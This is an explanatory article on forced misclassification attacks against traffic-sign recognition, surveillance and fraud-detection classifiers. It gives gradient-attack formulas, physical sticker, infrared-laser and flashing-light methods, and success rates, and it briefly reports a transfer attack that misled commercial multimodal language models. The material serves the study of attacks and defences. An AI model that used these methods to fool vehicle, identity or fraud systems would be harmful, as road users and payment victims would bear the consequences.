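# Forced misclassification in traffic-sign recognition, surveillance and fraud detection

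## How a classifier can be made to give a wrong answer

Forced misclassification is the deliberate alteration of an input, or of a machine-learning system itself, so that the system gives a wrong output that suits whoever made the change. The system is usually a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, in most cases by scoring each class. Researchers showed in 2004 how to fool linear spam filters, which the US standards agency lists among the early targets in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Others have since fooled models that recognise road signs, find and identify people on camera, and score payments for fraud.

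### Three systems and what acts on their outputs

A car's sign-recognition system receives frames from a camera. A detector is a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and assigns it a class. It may identify the sign by itself, or a separate classifier may name the sign inside the box. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2025) uses LISA-CNN, a small research classifier trained on photographs of US signs. Given a Street View picture of a stop sign, LISA-CNN returned "stop" with 85.42% confidence; for a yield sign, its confidence was 68.30%. In a car, the planning software acts on the class, for example by braking, and nobody checks the class first unless a driver is paying attention.

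In a surveillance system, a detector marks the people in each video frame, and a face-recognition model may compare their faces with stored pictures to identify them. The result goes to a guard or an investigator, or directly to a lock. Online identity checks also use face recognition, and attacks on them are already routine. NIST reports that ID.me, a service that checked identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits.

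A fraud-detection system takes in a payment record, a row of fields such as an amount, a surname and an email address, and produces a risk score that estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which payments with a low score go through automatically, while a human investigator may inspect the risky ones and decide whether to block them. An attacker may therefore have to get past a person as well as a model.

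### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier's score is turned into a decision by comparing it with a threshold that somebody has set. The obvious threshold for two classes is 0.5, but operators set it much lower for fraud detection because fraud is rare, and a model trained on mostly honest payments gives low risk scores to nearly everything. The threshold affects both recall, which is the share of real positives that the system flags, and precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real positives.

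Cartella and colleagues tested a lower threshold on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as frauds. Before the change, their model caught 38.1% of the bad applications (its recall), and 66.6% of its alarms were correct (its precision). At a threshold of 0.192, recall rose to 95.2% and precision fell to 42.6%, so more than half of the alarms were false. Overall accuracy dropped from 75.7% to 60.0%, but a lender who fears bad loans more than wasted checks would prefer the lower threshold. It also makes an attack harder, because an application that scores 0.4 no longer gets through.

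Detectors have a threshold too, and discard any box whose score falls below it. In a hiding attack, the attacker lowers the score of every box around a real object below the threshold, so the detector misses the object. In an appearing attack, the attacker raises a box's score above the threshold so that the detector reports an object that isn't there. NIST considers detectors harder to fool than plain classifiers because the attacker has to defeat several boxes of different scales at once.

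### What the attacker changes, and to what end

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial example. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the model during training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. NIST credits the first backdoor to BadNets, a 2017 project that added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The resulting classifier worked normally except on images containing the patch, which it assigned to the chosen class. A backdoor attack requires access during training and again when the trigger is added, whereas an evasion attack requires access only to the input.

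Either kind of attack can be targeted, meaning it aims at one particular wrong output, or untargeted, meaning any wrong output will do. The difference is large for a stop sign, because "speed limit 45" may send a car through a junction, while "yield" may only change how it slows down. The difference disappears in fraud detection, since a model with two classes has only one possible wrong output for each input. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, so targeted and untargeted rates for the same model measure different things.

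### Why a small change can be enough

According to NIST, two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues got malicious PDF files past several widely used kinds of classifier, in work first presented in 2013 (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues attacked image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it.

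The direction of a change to an image can matter much more than its size. In one experiment, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise so strong that a person could hardly read them. It misclassified every digit when the perturbation was about a sixteenth as strong but designed for that network.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the logit $z$, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. Take a toy fraud model with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, and a payment whose three fields have the values 1, 0.5 and 1:

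$$z = 2(1) - 1(0.5) + 0.5(1) - 1 = 1.0, \qquad \sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$$

The model flags the payment at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the attacker can change each field by up to 0.4. The most effective attack lowers the fields with positive weights and raises the field with the negative weight, each by the full 0.4. Every change then reduces the weighted sum, for a total drop of 0.4 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.4.

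| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Logit | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | | |
| Original payment | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Altered payment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The altered payment passes. Of the eight ways to move three fields up or down by 0.4, only this one takes the logit below zero, though one other brings it to exactly zero. With the threshold of 0.192, the same change would fail, and the attacker would have to move every field by nearly 0.70.

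A change of 0.4 is not small next to values of 0.5 and 1, but the change needed in each input can shrink as the number of inputs grows. This is the core of the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If a model has $n$ inputs whose weights have an average size of $m$, and the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction, the logit moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With weights of size 0.001, a step of 0.007 moves the logit by about 1.05, enough to cancel the logit of the toy payment. Random noise is a poor attack because steps of the same size with random signs mostly offset one another, and would typically move the logit by only about 0.003.

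### The gradient attacks

A deep network has no single list of weights that links its inputs to its output, but close to a given input, a gradient can serve as one. The gradient used here measures how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, is a number that grows as the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ for input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input instead, and changes the input to raise the loss.

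Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each input value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. That is an untargeted attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the targeted form beside it, in which the wanted class $t$ replaces the true label and the plus becomes a minus, because the attacker now wants a low loss for the wrong answer:

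$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

The toy payment was a case of FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.4$. The method is exact for a linear model like that one, because no other change within the same limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic model that told handwritten threes from sevens, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is only an approximation for deeper networks, but it made one such network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so a high confidence score doesn't show that an input is genuine.

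A single large step can overshoot, since the gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

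Here $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the length of a step, and $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. $\Pi$ is projection, which moves the input back to the nearest permitted point if a step takes it outside the permitted set. On the toy model, PGD would do no better than FGSM because the gradient has the same signs everywhere.

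How good is PGD at finding the worst case? Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and compared the losses it ended with. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients alone is unlikely to do much better. This is a conjecture with good experimental support, and they did not rule out rare, much worse inputs that gradients fail to reach. They also wrote attack and defence as one problem:

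$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker searching for the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss the most. The defender searches for parameters that keep the loss low despite that perturbation, which is the outer minimum. Adversarial training attempts to find such parameters by training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

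### Attacks without access to the model

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which require knowledge of the model's parameters. Banks do not publish their fraud models, so a thief seldom has one to study. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. In Etim's black-box attack on signs, a search program pasted a picture of a lump of snow on the sign at many positions and angles and kept the placement that gave the most confident wrong class. More refined searches estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns, or follow the boundary between two classes when it returns only the class. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

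A transfer attack can work without querying the real model. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it on the real one. Szegedy and colleagues noticed early that this works, though unevenly. Digits altered to fool one network caused an error rate of 20.3% in a smaller network of the same type, but only 2.7% in one of a different design. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network.

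Attackers have become far better at fooling models whose parameters they cannot see. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked commercial models that take in pictures and answer in text. They used five openly available models to build perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 16/255 of its full range. The aim was to make a commercial model describe the altered picture as if it were a different one that they had chosen. In August 2026 they tested five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,000 pairs of pictures each. The attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini-3.7-Flash. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged the descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures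 sufficiently alike, which is a looser test than a change of class on a road sign. Even so, keeping a model's parameters secret is evidently weak protection when similar models are free to download.

Why a perturbation that fools one model can also fool another is still an open question. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that their linear account explained it, because models that do the same task end up with similar weights and so are most vulnerable in the same directions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field has reached no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change to one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,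 showed that superposition is sufficient to make small artificial networks vulnerable, but it may not be the main cause in large ones. Another explanation, which NIST mentions, is that models rely on patterns in the data that help predict the label but mean nothing to people.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, can be vulnerable to small input changes even before training, so the training data cannot be the only cause. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, a single gradient step flips the output of an untrained network with random weights with a probability of at least 95%. For a typical input of $d$ values, the step's length relative to the input is of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is essentially the smallest possible. For the picture with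 150,528 values, that is about a quarter of one per cent, times a constant that depends on the network. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, and training might in principle remove the weakness.

### The gradient as an explanation

A person who has to trust a classifier may want to know what its output rests on. An explanation, in the sense that matters here, is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and software often shows it as a heat map over the image. The method that computes it is an explainer. The simplest explainer is the gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For an image $I$ and a class with the score $S_c(I)$, the importance of pixel $i$ is

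$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(I)}{\partial I_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, each pixel's value on the map is the largest of the values for its three colour channels. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. In the toy model, the map of the logit consists of the sizes of the weights, (2, 1, 0.5), so the first field ranks as the most important.

The gradient map is calculated in almost the same way as the FGSM attack, but it keeps the size of each slope instead of the sign. The map measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. Fields 2 and 3 of the original payment contributed −0.5 and +0.5 to the logit, yet the map scores field 2 twice as high as field 3.

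Such a map could not expose an attack in the toy model, because the weights, and therefore the map, stay the same when the payment changes. In a deep network, however, the gradient depends on the input, so the map can change. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows ordinary adversarial images whose maps look clearly different from those of the originals, a difference a human reviewer could notice. It also presents explanation-aware attacks, which control both the map and the output.

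### How free the attacker is

The formulas assume that the attacker can set every input value at will. This is rarely true outside the laboratory, and the limits on what the attacker can change differ between the three systems.

An attacker who alters a road sign controls its printed surface but not the pixels that the camera records. As the car approaches, the sign grows and turns in the frame and the light changes, so a perturbation that works from one spot may fail a metre further on. Attackers therefore optimise the perturbation over many simulated views at once, a technique known as expectation over transformation. They usually do not try to make the change invisible, since stickers can be in plain sight as long as drivers ignore them.

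A pattern on clothing, spectacles or a carried object must also work at different distances and in different light, even as the object bends and moves with its wearer. It covers only a small part of the picture and must not attract the attention of people nearby. NIST notes that printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition were one of the first physical attacks. The attacker could alter only the strip of the face that the frames covered.

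A payment record has no viewing angle, and the values arrive exactly as the attacker typed them. But some fields accept only certain values, and the system fills in others itself, such as the total that a customer has borrowed in the past. These limits can make an attack fail. Suppose that, in the toy payment, the attacker cannot change field 2 and field 3 must be either 0 or 1, so the system rounds 0.6 back to 1. Only the change to field 1 remains. The logit falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the probability is 0.55, and the model still flags the payment.

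Real attackers do not always use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had created using cropping, masking and blurring. Success rates for FGSM or PGD therefore measure what a skilled attacker could achieve, but are a poor estimate of how often anyone tries these methods.

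## Altering what a sign-reading camera sees

An adversarial pattern on a road sign has to be printed and then filmed by a moving camera in changing light before it reaches the classifier. Before *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), other researchers had found that examples made by the standard methods often stopped working after a minor change of viewpoint, which suggested that real systems might be safe in practice.

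### What the road does to a perturbation

Distance causes much of the distortion in a printed adversarial pattern. A sign that fills hundreds of pixels up close may fill only a few dozen from further away, so neighbouring spots of the pattern merge into one pixel, and light and dark spots cancel out. A change of angle squeezes the pattern, and a cloud or a low sun shifts all its colours. Any of these can alter the pixel values far more than an FGSM step of 0.007 does, and in directions the attacker did not choose.

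*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes other obstacles besides movement. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record, so a physical perturbation has to be fairly strong. Printers cannot reproduce every colour and get others slightly wrong. Digital attacks usually alter the whole image, but an attacker on a road controls only the sign, not the background.

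### Averaging over many views

Athalye and colleagues' remedy was expectation over transformation, or EOT. A toy example shows how it works. Imagine a sign with four squares, each of which the attacker can lighten or darken by one unit or leave alone. Lightening a square by one unit changes the score of the wrong class that the attacker wants by these amounts:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
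|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nearby | +3 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| From far away | +1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Average | +2 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |

An attacker who considers only the near view lightens squares 1, 3 and 4 and darkens square 2. This raises the wrong class's score by 7 from nearby but lowers it by 2 from far away. An attacker who uses the average of the two views lightens squares 1 and 4, darkens square 3 and leaves square 2 unchanged. This raises the score by 3 from nearby and by 4 from far away. If the wrong class needs a rise of 2.5 to win, the first pattern works only from nearby, while the second works at both distances.

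EOT does this for a very large number of views. Let $T$ be a collection of random transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and let $y^*$ be the class the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the altered input $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

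The first term is the average, over all views, of the log-probability the model gives to the target class. The second is the average visible difference $d$ between the altered and the original object, and the attacker chooses its weight $\lambda$. Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so the program uses a few new random views for each gradient step.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. Over 1,000 simulated views per photograph, the network gave the target class 96.4% of the time on average and the right class 0.9% of the time. For the unaltered photographs, it gave the right class in 70.0% of views. The method also works for solid objects, because each pixel in a simple computer rendering is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface, so the gradient can be computed. Across 200 combinations of a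 simulated object and a target class, the network gave the target class in 83.4% of views on average.

They then 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It classified the baseball as an espresso, the intended result, in 59 and as a baseball in ten.

In the toy example, this robustness reduced the gain in the near view from 7 to 3. In general, the wider the range of views, the larger the perturbation has to be. The attacker must also guess which transformations the real camera will produce.

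### A stop sign that becomes a speed limit

Eykholt and colleagues did not want to rely on simulated views alone, because simulations can miss physical effects. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, also draws on real photographs of the sign at different distances, at different angles and in different light. With the loss $L$ from the gradient attacks, RP2 searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

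$$\lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(M\delta),\; y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS is a non-printability score. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, so a colour the printer can match adds nothing to the score. The last term is the loss averaged over the photographs $x_i$, where $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in each one.

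The masks were shaped like graffiti or abstract art to pass for ordinary vandalism. The attacks aimed to make LISA-CNN classify a US stop sign as "speed limit 45". A printed poster of an altered stop sign succeeded at all 15 tested combinations of distance and angle, with an average confidence of 80.51%. Stickers in the abstract-art design also succeeded in all 15, though sometimes narrowly, as in one view where confidence was 37% for "speed limit 45" and 31% for "stop". The graffiti design succeeded in 66.67% of the tests. In video from a moving car, LISA-CNN classified the sign with abstract-art stickers as "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

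The researchers got these results with a white-box attack on a classifier they had built themselves, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the success rate for the chosen class averaged 70%. In a car, a detector does the cropping. Another group had reported in 2017 that physical examples made to fool classifiers did not fool standard detectors, so it was still unclear whether RP2 posed a threat on the road.

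### Hiding a sign and inventing one

In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which later papers call SIB, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues attacked detectors directly and treated hiding attacks and appearing attacks as separate problems. A hiding attack requires access to the real sign and may cause a car to drive through a junction, whereas an appearing attack needs only a poster and may cause a car to brake for no reason.

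For a hiding attack, SIB minimises

$$\alpha\, C \;+\; \beta\, p \;+\; \frac{c}{D}$$

Here $C$ is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, $p$ is the probability that the object is a stop sign, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ are weights. $D$ measures how far the altered sign differs from a clean one in the network's inner layers. A large $D$ means that the pattern disrupts the features of the sign before they reach the output, which turned out to make the attack more robust. For an appearing attack, the loss is

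$$1 - C \;+\; \beta \sum_j \big(p_j - y_j\big)^2$$

The attack optimises the poster to raise the detector's confidence at the poster's location and to move the class probabilities $p_j$ towards the values $y_j$ for the sign the attacker wants. Detectors search for objects at several scales, so Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another so that the whole poster works from far away and its centre works from nearby.

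The two attacks work best at different distances. Hiding succeeded in 89% of video frames on average at 20 to 25 metres but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a detector has more pixels to use as the sign gets closer. The appearing attack was strongest at short range, with a success rate of over 98% at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. The detector may therefore recognise a hidden sign once the car is near, but perhaps too late for the car to stop. Zhao and colleagues cite figures that put the braking distance at about 20 metres for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road.

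Surroundings also affect whether an attack works. A pattern that hid a stop sign from the detector YOLO v3 in 92.4% of frames indoors did so in only 53% outdoors, where stop signs usually stand. Removing the sign's pole raised the outdoor rate to 76.6%. Detectors evidently learn an object's usual surroundings as well as the object itself, so laboratory tests can considerably overstate how well a hiding attack works. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed the simulated sign in realistic street scenes, which raised their method's average success against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%. Disrupting the detector's inner layers as well raised it to 60%.

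In driving tests at up to 30 km/h, both attacks succeeded in 60% to 81% of frames. A passenger filmed the signs on a phone and the researchers ran the detector on the video, so no car acted on the detector's output. Patterns built on the detector Faster R-CNN to hide signs also fooled other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, but most of those built on YOLO v3 did so in less than 20%.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, brought the simulated views closer to what a car's camera records. Their method, which others call FTE, adds blur to imitate a shaking camera and lowers the resolution to imitate distance. A filter restricts the optimisation to the bounding boxes that belong to the sign. FTE has a separate loss function for each of four aims: hiding a sign, making one appear, changing a sign's class to any other, and changing it to a chosen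 class. The researchers generated the patterns using YOLO v5 and then drove a 2021 production car towards them. The hiding attack and the untargeted attack fooled the car's own sign recognition.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already described altered speed-limit signs that a commercial system consistently misread in real driving.

How good were these methods? Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, collected the success rates from the original papers and rebuilt the attacks with the same models and distances:

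| Method | Reported success | Success when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The RP2 figure is probably for a later version that attacks detectors, since the original attacked only classifiers. The attacks are reproducible, and SIB did better than its inventors had reported. But each rate applies to the detector and distances that the attack's inventors chose, so the table does not rank the methods. The rates also do not predict results on commercial cars. When Wang and colleagues tested sign-hiding attacks on such cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect.

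### Pictures that only a detector takes for signs

The SIB and FTE posters look like coloured noise, which a driver or road inspector might find odd. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes an earlier method that altered ordinary advertisements and logos so that a classifier identified them as a chosen traffic sign, with a reported success rate of over 95%.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image model to generate the picture. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a written prompt remains. The paper's method, DiffSign, makes appearing attacks by adjusting the starting noise and some of the numbers that steer the generation, rather than editing the pixels directly. The result still looks like something the model might have generated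 anyway, such as a ghost or a panda on a plain background, but a detector identifies it as a stop sign.

This can work because people and detectors rely on different features. Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign and showed the resulting pictures to 100 people and a detector. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector detected one in 82% of cases. It detected one in 62% of cases without the usual shape and 69% without the usual colour. An attacker can therefore remove the word, which people depend on most, and keep much of what the detector uses.

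Without constraints, the optimisation can succeed in ways that are useless to the attacker, such as hiding small stop signs in the background of the picture. To prevent this, as soon as the detector finds the wanted sign, DiffSign cuts that object out, pastes it into a street scene and continues with the object alone. A filter also restricts the loss to the $k$ boxes that overlap the object most. Success against stop-sign detection was 82.2% with this filter and 19.2% without it.

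The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max(0,\; \tau - s_j)^2, \qquad L_s = 1 - \cos\big(E_i(X),\, E_t(\rho_m)\big)$$

The detection loss $L_d$ penalises only boxes whose score $s_j$ for the wanted sign is below the detector's threshold $\tau$. The similarity loss $L_s$ uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, which are close together when a text fits a picture. $E_i(X)$ is the list for the picture, and $E_t(\rho_m)$ is the list for the masked prompt.

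The masked prompt keeps the picture from turning into a real stop sign. The full prompt describes both the sign and the attacker's motif, such as a ghost painted on it. Masking removes the description of the sign, so CLIP scores the picture only on the ghost. Without the detection loss, the attack's success rate was 0.9%. Without the similarity loss, it rose slightly, to 88.6%, but the pictures often contained a legible "STOP", which made them forged signs that people would also read as stop signs.

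Style control lets the attacker start from an existing image instead of random noise. This can be a picture whose look the result should keep, or a real sign whose text is replaced with a new motif. For stop signs, style control mostly affects appearance, because the text-to-image model was trained on many images of them. Its training covered few Chinese speed-limit signs, and for these the attack succeeded 14.6% of the time without style control and 82.5% when the program started from a picture of the real sign.

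### How well DiffSign works

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures and filmed them outdoors at up to 30 metres, from several angles, in sun, under cloud and at night. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames on average. It reported the false 5 km/h limit in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions, but the false stop sign in 85.4% in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

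They built all the pictures on YOLO v5. On six other detectors, the false stop sign succeeded in 64% to 100% of frames, although they ran this test only in sunshine and with the camera straight ahead. They compared the attack with earlier methods in simulation, using 1,000 random placements of each attack and eight detectors. One of the earlier methods, NDD, also uses a text-to-image model but does not optimise the picture against a detector. It appears twice below, with and without the word "STOP" in the picture. The middle column, calculated from the individual results, is the average over the seven detectors not used to build the attack.

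| Attack | Detector it was built on | Seven other detectors | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDD without "STOP" | 8.3% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| NDD with "STOP" | 39.9% | 46.7% | 45.8% |
| SIB | 98.6% | 5.4% | 17.0% |
| DiffSign | 82.2% | 82.8% | 82.7% |

SIB nearly always fools the detector it was built against but rarely fools others, whereas DiffSign works almost as well on detectors it was not built against. Such transfer matters most for attacks on cars, because carmakers do not publish their models. Ma and colleagues do not know why DiffSign's pictures transfer so well. They could not reproduce FTE from its published description, so their comparison omits the earlier method with the highest reported success. DiffSign's success rate against one detector, DETR, was 42.0% in the simulation but 99% in the sunny outdoor test, so the choice of test can affect the measured success rate as much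 as the choice of attack.

Ma and colleagues drove production cars from two leading brands past the printed pictures, ten times for each scenario, and watched the display. One of the cars did not support stop signs, so they used a 5 km/h limit sign and, on another car, a "children crossing" sign. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This is strong evidence that the attack can work on commercial models as well as research ones, although the runs were few and all took place on a sunny afternoon. The tests did not cover false stop signs on these cars, and DiffSign was weaker with stop signs.

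In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the type in question, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. SIB did equally well, but 68% thought that NDD pictures with the word "STOP" contained a real sign. When asked "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?", 41% said yes for DiffSign, compared with 12% for SIB and 14% for FTE. Most people therefore still found the DiffSign pictures unlikely. However, respondents judged the images at leisure, whereas a driver who passes a poster in two seconds may pay it no attention.

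### Patches along the edge

Hiding or changing a real sign still requires altering the sign itself. Most patches cover the number, arrow or word in the middle, which is the part drivers read. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TSEP-Attack, a method that confines the change to a band along the sign's edge, where drivers seldom look.

One program traces the sign's outline to create the mask, and a neural network then generates a patch to fit it. The loss rewards misclassification and penalises any mismatch with the sign in colour, texture or frequency, meaning how finely light and dark alternate across the surface. The best success rate was 90%. Printed versions also worked from various distances and angles. As in RP2, the targets were classifiers that received a picture of the sign, so the 90% does not include the step in which a car's detector finds the sign.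 If attacks like this work on the road, inspecting signs for odd stickers will be a less reliable safeguard.

### Attacks by light

Light can alter what the camera records without leaving anything on the sign. Drivers can see projected colours and shadows, but they cannot see infrared light, which ordinary camera sensors record as a false colour, often purple. Most cameras therefore have a filter that blocks infrared. Some car cameras lack this filter because they work better at night without it.

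In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) reflected an infrared laser off road signs, so that a camera without an infrared filter recorded a bright patch that people could not see. The attack was untargeted, using a black-box search to find the patch that most reliably caused any wrong class. It succeeded in up to 100% of cases indoors and at least 80.5% outdoors with a car moving no faster than 13 km/h. Manufacturers seldom disclose whether their cameras have the filter, so the number of exposed cars is unknown.

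PatchCleanser, a defence meant to guarantee correct outputs despite a small patch, gave false guarantees in at least 33.5% of cases. Sato and colleagues had more success with a test for the physical traces of laser light. It caught 96% of the attacks and raised a false alarm for 6.7% of clean images.

Later work has made infrared attacks more precise. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success of over 90% at almost all camera positions tested, including for attacks that aimed for a specific wrong class. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display whose pattern the attacker can change or trigger, whereas earlier infrared attacks used fixed patterns or continuous light. Someone who inspects the sign when the pattern is not showing may find nothing, even with an infrared camera.

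Pulsed light interferes earlier, while the camera is still assembling the picture. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to capture scenes with both bright and dark areas. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a method that assumes the light stays constant. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption with a flashing lamp, which adds different amounts of light to each exposure. The merged picture can come out too bright, washed out or even too dark.

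On an iPhone 16 Pro, the attack's flashing light made half of the frames at least 80% darker than steady light of the same strength did. On a home security camera, about a third of frames were that much darker. Randomly timed flashes did not have the same effect on the security camera, so brightness alone cannot explain the darkening. HDR cannot fully explain it either, because 27% of frames from a camera without HDR also lost at least half their brightness. In simulations, the attack was strong at night and weak by day.

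Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The image of a traffic cone darkened severely in 23.0% of frames. A speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around it, and never darkened severely. The team did not measure whether any model misread the sign, so the attack has not yet been shown to cause misclassification in sign recognition. A possible remedy is to compare the exposures before merging them. In a simulated night-time test, this check found the spoilt exposure in all 756 cases, and discarding it cut the typical error in brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%. The test spoilt only the longest of three exposures each time, but an attacker might not target only that one.

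## From a misread sign to a wrong action by the car

Most success rates for attacks on signs are measured per video frame, but a car does not brake or accelerate because of one frame. In a self-driving system, a tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame, a planner decides how the car should respond, and a controller works the brakes and steering. In many cars on sale, the system only shows the sign on the dashboard, and the driver decides what to do. Any of these stages can keep a detector's error from affecting what the car does. According to the survey *SoK* (2022), nobody had yet tested a published stop-sign attack on a whole driving system.

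### Errors that come too late to matter

A tracker typically starts to follow an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, needs four frames to start and six to stop. If an attack hides a sign from the detector in five of every six frames, a success rate of 83%, but fails in every sixth, Apollo will keep following a sign it has already started to track.

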